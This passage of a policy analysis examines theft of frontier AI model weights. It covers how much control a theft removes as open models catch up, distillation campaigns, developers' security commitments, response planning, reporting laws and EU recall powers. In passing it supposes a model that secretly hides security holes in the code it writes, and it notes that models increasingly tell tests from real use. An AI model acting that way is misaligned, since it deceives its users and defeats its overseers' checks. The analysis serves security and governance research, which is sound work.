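| Days to months | The thief's lack of software and know-how | Stolen code, skilled engineers and coding agents | About a week for LLaMA (measured); days to months for a secret frontier model (judgement) |
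| Days to months | Takedown of public copies | New uploads and private sharing | Days unless the developer persists; judgement, from a few leaks |
| Days to months | Defenders' head start in computer security | Comparable open-weight models | Four to seven months against the public (measured by AISI); none against the thief after the theft |
| Years | Limits on running thousands of copies | Smuggling, better chips, smaller models and changes of policy | A few years, but none if the thief already has the chips; judgement |
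| Years | Lawsuits and prosecution | Late discovery, borders and legal deadlines | Three to five years to begin a case in the United States (set by law); effect on the thief is judgement |
| Years | Tracing, sanctions, deterrence and agreements on use | Retraining, new holders and weakening political will | Possibly years; judgement. Nobody can verify deletion at any point |
| Years | Encryption of the stolen file | Theft of the key | As long as the key stays secret; judgement |
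| Unaffected | Patches that users have installed, and other defences such as vaccines | Newer models may find new ways to attack | Lasting against the known danger; follows from how they work |
| Unaffected | Correction of the developer's own service | Nothing in the theft itself | Lasting; follows from the developer's control of its machines |

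## How much does a theft take away if similar models become public anyway?

Open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones. If a thief takes a model's weights in September and anyone can download an equally capable model in November, the developer seems to lose only two months of control. This reasoning is largely right for a dangerous ability in a model already on sale. It is weaker if the thief takes the model before release, and it doesn't apply to faults that rival models don't share.

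### The case that theft changes little

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (programming the visible part of websites). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, 48 days after Fable 5's release.

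Suppose a thief had copied Fable 5's weights on its first day. Anthropic could not have corrected that copy, but seven weeks later the thief could have downloaded a rival model for free, and nobody could have withdrawn that one either. From then on, recalling Fable 5 would have taken it away from Anthropic's customers without keeping similar abilities from people who wanted to misuse them.

The money a thief saves also shrinks over time. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost $125 million in a year and about $31 million in two. The open model may be cheaper to run as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an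 open-weight model that got equally far. Those are advertised prices, so the gap in hardware costs may differ.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to test the objection. It defines the marginal risk of an open model as the risk of intentional misuse that the model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology, such as web search. A model that recites facts about dangerous viruses adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts.

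Their analysis has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, estimates the existing risk, and lists the current defences. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk in two cases and reached different conclusions. In early 2024 they judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because an open image model lets someone with no skill make pictures of a particular person, and many such models run on a phone. Six of the seven published misuse studies they examined left out part of the analysis.

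The framework is for models that developers publish, but it allows for other comparisons, so it can be adapted to theft by asking what a stolen copy adds to the public models available on the same date. For a criminal who wants to find software flaws, the stolen copy adds less whenever someone publishes a better open model.

However, the low rating for software flaws was based on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Theft can make that assumption false, because someone who steals an unreleased model has a better tool than almost any defender.

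### How many days does a theft cost?

Open-weight models were 93 days behind closed ones on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka counted the days since a closed model on public sale first matched the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models over time on a common scale. That first happened on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so open models took 64 days to catch up. The gap then grew to 93 days by 3 December because nobody published a better open model.

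As a worked example, suppose Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 by 1 June, an invented date three months before its release. The table shows how many days Anthropic could have kept the model's abilities from the thief if it had kept sole control of the model. The count stops on 4 November, when anyone could download a comparable model.

| Date of theft | State of the model | Correction time lost |
|---|---|---|
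| 1 June | Finished but unreleased | 156 days |
| 1 September | Released that day | 64 days |
| 1 October | On sale for a month | 34 days |
| 1 December | A comparable open model is already public | None |

The theft in June takes away almost two and a half times as many days as the theft on release day. The extra 92 days are also more valuable, because Anthropic could have used them to retrain or cancel the model without cutting off any customers.

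The count should stop on 4 November only for abilities that K3.1 Pro really shares. Epoch AI gives two reasons why comparisons like this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models.

The gap also varies by ability. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. With that gap, a theft on release day would take away about 200 days of correction time for hacking, roughly three times the 64 days in the table.

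### Distillation

Open-weight models catch up quickly partly because their developers learn from closed models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. A Stanford team built Alpaca this way in 2023 with 52,000 examples.

According to the September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies have used distillation on a much larger scale, extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper. The companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's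 AI Distillation Campaigns* gives Anthropic's figures for three of the companies, which used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total before K3's launch, because it was offline from 12 June to 1 July. So Moonshot probably used the data to improve a model it had already mostly built. That would fit the blogger thezvi's judgement in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training.

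Some details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 went on sale in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The main accusation has better support, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each reported such distillation campaigns in February 2026. All three companies, however, have a commercial interest in stopping them.

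Distillation copies how a model responds to the kinds of prompts the distiller sends. In the exchanges that Anthropic traced to Moonshot, for example, Moonshot concentrated on using software tools and the reasoning a model needs to work as an agent. Distillation does not copy the weights or any abilities that those prompts did not draw out. The original's safeguards may not carry over either, and Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken them.

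The White House acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also said that such models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

K3 fits both descriptions. It beat Fable 5 at front-end coding, but it performed significantly below the latest frontier models on hacking in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. One possible reason is that Anthropic's filters block many hacking requests or pass them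 to an older model, so a distiller would collect few good examples. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would get all its skills, including hacking.

A developer can also resist distillation while it is happening, because the requests pass through its own machines. It can ban the accounts, though Anthropic found that new ones replaced them within hours. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful as training data.

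Someone who steals an unreleased model gets abilities that other companies can't yet copy through distillation, because there is no public service to distil from. If the developer then postpones the release, companies that rely on distillation may take longer to catch up, which would prolong the thief's advantage.

### What people do with the time

How much a 64-day delay matters depends on what defenders would do during it. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious software flaws, and defenders with access to it fix one a day from its release. Someone who steals the model on release day can attack all 100, while someone who waits 64 days for a comparable open model finds only 36 left. If defenders fix nothing, both attackers find all 100, and the theft only lets the attacks start 64 days earlier.

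Even a lead of a few days can be useful to an attacker. Epoch AI describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. The result also supports the objection that theft takes away little if similar models become public anyway, because anyone can now do this without stealing a model.

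A thief might instead use the time for AI research, one of the better reasons to steal an unreleased model. Ord explains how a strong model can help train its successor. The strong model attempts many mathematical proofs or computer programs, a checker picks out the correct ones, and the developer trains the next model on those. The next model can then produce better examples. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved in a similar way. It played 25,000 games against itself, using a slow search to choose good moves, and then learned to predict those moves without the search. It repeated this cycle many times.

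Suppose the stolen model doubles the speed of the thief's research. Between 1 June and 4 November, the thief would do 312 days' work in 156. When everyone else got a comparable model, the thief would still have the results of the extra 156 days, perhaps including a better model of its own.

Most of this advantage comes from stealing the model before release. Once the developer sells access to it, a state could do much of the same research through a reseller's accounts, unless the developer's bans and filters prevented it.

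For both defenders and the thief's researchers, the time before similar models become public matters most when the stolen model is far more capable than any public one. It no longer matters when a public model can do the same work.

### Faults that a rival's model does not share

Alignment differs from capability because it concerns what a model tends to do. Suppose Anthropic discovers in 2027 that Fable 5.1 occasionally hides security holes in the code it writes. Even if K3.1 Pro has a similar score on a capability index, that would be no evidence that K3.1 Pro also hides them, since a different company trained it.

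If Anthropic still had sole control of Fable 5.1, it could withdraw the model and stop it from writing more faulty code, no matter how many equally capable models were public. After a theft, the thief's copy could go on writing such code, and Anthropic could not recall it, even if K3.1 Pro might serve the thief as a replacement. For a fault like this, the count of lost days continues past 4 November for as long as anyone runs the stolen copy.

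Kapoor and colleagues did not design their framework for such cases. It covers intentional misuse, and they acknowledge that it cannot account for risks nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which an AI takes over. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a later work that also compares open models with existing ones, points out that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a comparison on release day may miss harm that appears later.

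A theft can add to the alignment risk even when it adds no capability that a public model lacks. Suppose a stolen model and a public one each have a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault, and that the chances are independent. If only the public model can't be recalled, there is a 5% chance that an uncorrectable model has such a fault. If the stolen model can't be recalled either, the chance that at least one of them has such a fault is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. But if both models can certainly write a dangerous computer virus, that ability can't be recalled even without the theft.

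Distillation could make the two chances less independent. A model trained on another's answers may pick up faults visible in those answers, such as a habit of flattering the user. It is less likely to pick up a fault that appears only in rare situations, because the people training the model may never have collected an example.

A stolen model may have no serious hidden faults, and the thief may stop using it once a better one is free to download. Interest in miqu seems to have faded this way. But if the thief has already used the stolen model to write training data for its own next model, some faults might carry over to that model, where the original developer would have little chance of finding them.

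## What can be arranged before a theft so that fewer options depend on secrecy?

A developer can prepare for theft by making it harder and by setting up measures that will still work if someone steals the weights. The leading developers have published much more about preventing theft than about measures that would work afterward. Their firmest commitments deal mainly with criminals and ordinary insiders rather than states, and Anthropic has withdrawn some of its earlier commitments. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish plans and report some incidents, but a thief can ignore a legal order to recall a model.

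### What the leading developers promise

Many AI companies publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. When tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the company is supposed to apply certain protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares 12 of these frameworks. Eleven include measures to protect weights, and eight include conditions for halting development.

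The table shows what three developers say about weights. SL2 to SL4 are levels on RAND's scale. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own standard, which differs from RAND's SL3.

| Developer | Dangerous ability | Security for the weights | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | SL2+ | Insiders and well-resourced groups outside government |
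| Google DeepMind | Making AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automating the work of its AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states |
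| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts who could design new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; SL4 recommended for the industry | As above; well-resourced groups under the recommendation |
| Anthropic | Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Security research and closer internal monitoring; SL4 recommended for the industry | Top-tier states under the recommendation |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Security controls during development; no RAND level | None named |
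| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in the same fields | Safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | None named |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most specific. The company added its own level to RAND's scale, SL2+, which combines SL2 with measures such as background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and mock attacks that imitate well-resourced groups.

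Google DeepMind considers SL2+ enough for a model that could help with biological weapons, because the people who would gain most from such help are unlikely to be able to break into a well-defended company. But the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or a careless insider could post them online. For hacking, the company accepts that states might want the model, but expects automated defences to limit the damage enough that tighter security would not be worth the harm to innovation. Project Glasswing only partly supports this expectation, since open-source maintainers had patched just 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2026.

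These levels are recommendations. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches how other developers protect similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking, even though the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic does give its strongest models ASL-3 protection, but it does so because they could help with chemical and biological weapons.

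OpenAI's commitments are the hardest to check because its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not specify how strong an attacker its security measures should stop. The framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, lists sensible measures, including encryption, detailed logs, and a rule that several people must approve access to weights.

### Promises that have become weaker

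On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard.

Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This argument is reasonable for an insider who keeps the weights or gives them to one government. It is weaker for an insider who publishes them, since a single employee of a Mistral customer put miqu on the internet.

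Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, explain that the old policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. For the most dangerous models, those protections included security roughly equal to SL4. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but the new policy drops the pause commitment and makes SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry.

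Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to prefer it to a promise the company might not keep. They also pointed out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. They still worry, among other things, that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

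The competition argument applies better to weights when rivals have equally capable models. If two companies have similar models and one has poor security, a state can steal from that one, and the other's expensive defences do little to prevent misuse. A company with a clear lead can't use this argument, as Anthropic partly accepts. It promises to delay development if it has a model that could automate AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

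OpenAI's record is harder to judge. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to continue developing a model only if safeguards kept its risk at "high" or below, and to tailor security to prevent theft of high-risk models. The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again.

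Google DeepMind, by contrast, raised its recommended security level for misuse risks, which had previously been only SL2. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member, supports the higher standard but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Why security should come before training

Developers save copies of a model during training, so a thief can steal it before training is finished. If a developer improves security only after tests show that the model is dangerous, a dangerous file will have had weaker protection until then.

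Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 February, discovers on 1 April that it has crossed a threshold, and has the required security working by 1 July. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a month under the old security and 0.2% under the new. Over those five months, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If the new security had been ready before training ended, the chance would have been 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1%. Postponing the release until July would protect the public from misuse through the developer's service, but would not reduce the chance of theft.

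OpenAI faced a version of this problem with Astra. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

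Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to isolate its testing environments, restrict network access and strengthen the encryption of weights before that confirmation, during Astra's development. But the model already existed by then, and it is unclear how long it had its most dangerous abilities before the new protections were in place.

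According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the ASL-3 standard because it expected a later model to need it, even though its best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not.

Anthropic may not manage this again. In its public roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, the point at which it recommends SL4 for the industry. It aims to make a major improvement in its own security by 1 July 2027, with only "a strong majority" of the planned measures complete by then. It does not treat these goals as firm commitments.

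The roadmap also shows how hard it is to plan for the strongest attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a study of extreme security by more than four months so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the matching physical security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier targets, describes a second project, a way to check that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal tampering, but it would not stop a thief from copying the weights.

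A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argues that SL4 would be too little for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, because the model would be so valuable that states would make stealing it a top priority, and SL4 is not meant to withstand that. The argument is sound, but in 2024 RAND doubted that anyone could yet build SL5, the level that is meant to withstand it.

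A developer that prepares early might pay for security it turns out not to need, because it can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. One solution is to assume that each new, larger model will cross the next threshold until tests show otherwise. OpenAI already does something similar when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out. For security, though, the company would have to make that assumption before training.

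### Protecting research methods as well

A thief who also takes the developer's research methods can build the next model as well as run the stolen one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to these methods. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with two years of secret improvements could do with one chip what would take a competitor eight.

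Methods are harder to guard than weights because researchers remember them and share them in documents, meetings and casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. Their main recommendation is to divide the information so that few people know all of it.

One proposal sets out five security levels for methods, in addition to the levels for weights. The first two consist largely of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal secrecy classifications and bans external storage devices. The fourth would require companies to shield rooms against radio signals, restrict employees' travel, and plant false information to trace leaks. The fifth might include living quarters at the workplace and would forbid anyone from working on more than one of the most sensitive subjects.

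The experts consulted agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered strong physical security essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money. They agreed more about how much it would hinder research than about whether the benefit justified it. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so a company that might need them should start planning well before it decides to use them.

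### A plan for the day of a theft

The frameworks contain little about what to do once someone has the weights. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, but it publishes only an outline in which staff assess the incident, investigate its cause, contain it and decide whether the law requires a report. Companies have good reason to keep some details from attackers, but other organisations need to know their part in the response in advance.

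After a theft, the developer first has to stop further copying and find out which version the thief took. Complete records would save a lot of time, since Fireworks needed a month to tell the public that intruders had reached customers' weights. Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for signs of theft. Developers would be wise to store such records where an intruder who reaches the weights can't alter them.

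The developer should then warn those who can act. Government agencies may be able to identify the thief or negotiate with a state. Cloud companies can look for suspicious rentals, and other AI developers can watch for attacks prepared with the stolen model. An immediate public announcement would help everyone else prepare, but it might alert a thief whom investigators are still watching. The developer and the government should agree before any theft on who decides when to announce it and how long they may keep it secret.

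If the model is good at hacking, the developer can use its own copy to decide which software flaws to fix first. Suppose it runs the stolen version 20 times on the same program and finds flaw A in 18 runs and flaw B in one. A thief who ran it once would have about a 90% chance of finding A and a 5% chance of finding B. If the flaws are equally serious, the developer should fix A first when both affect the same number of machines, but B first if it affects 30 times as many, because 0.05 × 30 is 1.5, compared with 0.9 for A.

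The plan will fail if nobody is available to write the patches. Anthropic's experience with volunteer maintainers suggests that a developer should arrange money, engineers and a secure way to send reports to them before a theft. The developer could also approve a list of hospitals, utilities and other likely targets that would get access to the model as soon as a theft was discovered. For a model that could help make biological weapons, the most useful defences, such as vaccines and screening of DNA orders, would take far too long to build after a theft.

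Cutting off a thief's computing power also requires agreements made in advance. A cloud company is unlikely to close a large customer's account on an AI developer's suspicion alone. The two companies could agree on what evidence would be enough, who may request a suspension, and how the customer can appeal. Cloud companies would also need to check customers' identities before renting out thousands of chips. They should warn existing customers to watch for unexplained bills, since the thief might run the model on hacked accounts. These measures would not stop a thief that ran the model on 16 chips of its own.

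### Which thefts a developer must report

Developers may have to report a theft under the rules in the table. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

| Rule | Does theft of weights count by itself? | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No; it must result in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
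| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Probably not, after amendments | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days for a first report |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that discovers a foreign state has copied its best model does not have to report this as a critical safety incident unless the theft has led to injury or death. By then, most of the time for preparing defences may have passed. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of such incidents, which covered theft of weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought New York's act much closer to California's.

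Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter rule in a June policy paper. It would treat any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the developer's control as a critical safety incident, even if no one has been harmed. This would give governments a chance to act early, but it would not help with a theft the developer hasn't noticed, because all these deadlines start when the developer finds out.

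The laws also leave the level of security largely to the developer. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum, so a company that makes a vague promise has less to comply with than one that promises SL3. The EU code requires developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible for misuse but does not cover faults that only the secret model has.

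### What a recall order can reach

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Such an order works through the provider, so it would not reach a stolen copy. The act defines recall of an AI system as a measure to return, switch off or disable a system that the provider has made available to others, and the provider did not make the stolen copy available to the thief.

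National authorities can order distributors and other businesses in the EU to withdraw a dangerous AI system, so they could still act against a company that sold a chatbot built on stolen weights. The company might also count as a provider, although the act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and a thief has done neither. In practice, authorities could not use these powers against foreign intelligence agencies or criminals who hide their identity.

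Laws that require early reporting, security or support for defenders help more against theft than a power to recall models, because they can take effect before the theft or work without the thief's cooperation.

### Objections to tighter security

Tight security costs money and slows research. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a computing overhead of about 20%, so work that needed 1,000 chips would need roughly 1,200. The strictest protections for research methods would also prevent many of the conversations through which researchers get ideas. A developer can limit both effects by reserving the strictest rules for its most capable models and relaxing them when a comparable open-weight model appears. It should also consider the cost of a theft, which could wipe out a lead worth billions of dollars. That potential loss justifies the cheap measures in RAND's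 reports and early planning for those that take years, though it doesn't justify every measure.

Secrecy can also make companies harder to hold to account. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and give most of the rest a version with a few details removed. The change may well prevent leaks, but it leaves fewer people who could notice if the company understated a danger.

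Outside experts can fill some of this gap if they work under the same security rules as employees. Anthropic has promised an external review when a report on a highly capable model leaves out too much for the public to judge it. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside organisations that test Astra. Each tester is another possible route to the model, as the misuse of a contractor's access to Mythos Preview showed. However, most testers don't need a copy of the weights.

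A related objection is that securing the weights leaves too much power with a few companies, or with the government that helps guard the weights. Security against outsiders does not stop a chief executive from misusing the model. Anthropic recommends that the industry restrict even the most senior insiders once AI can automate research, and requiring several people to approve access would also help. Theft is a poor way to spread power, because if a state steals the weights in secret, one more powerful organisation has the model and the public gains nothing.

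Supporters of open models argue that publishing weights is safer, because many independent researchers can then find faults and every defender can use the model. This is a good argument for models whose dangers are modest or already widespread. It is weaker for a new model with a dangerous ability that defenders have not had time to prepare for, because nobody can reverse publication if it proves to be a mistake. A developer with secure weights can still publish them later, after testing the model and fixing the software it could attack. If someone steals the weights first, the developer can no longer choose when others get them.
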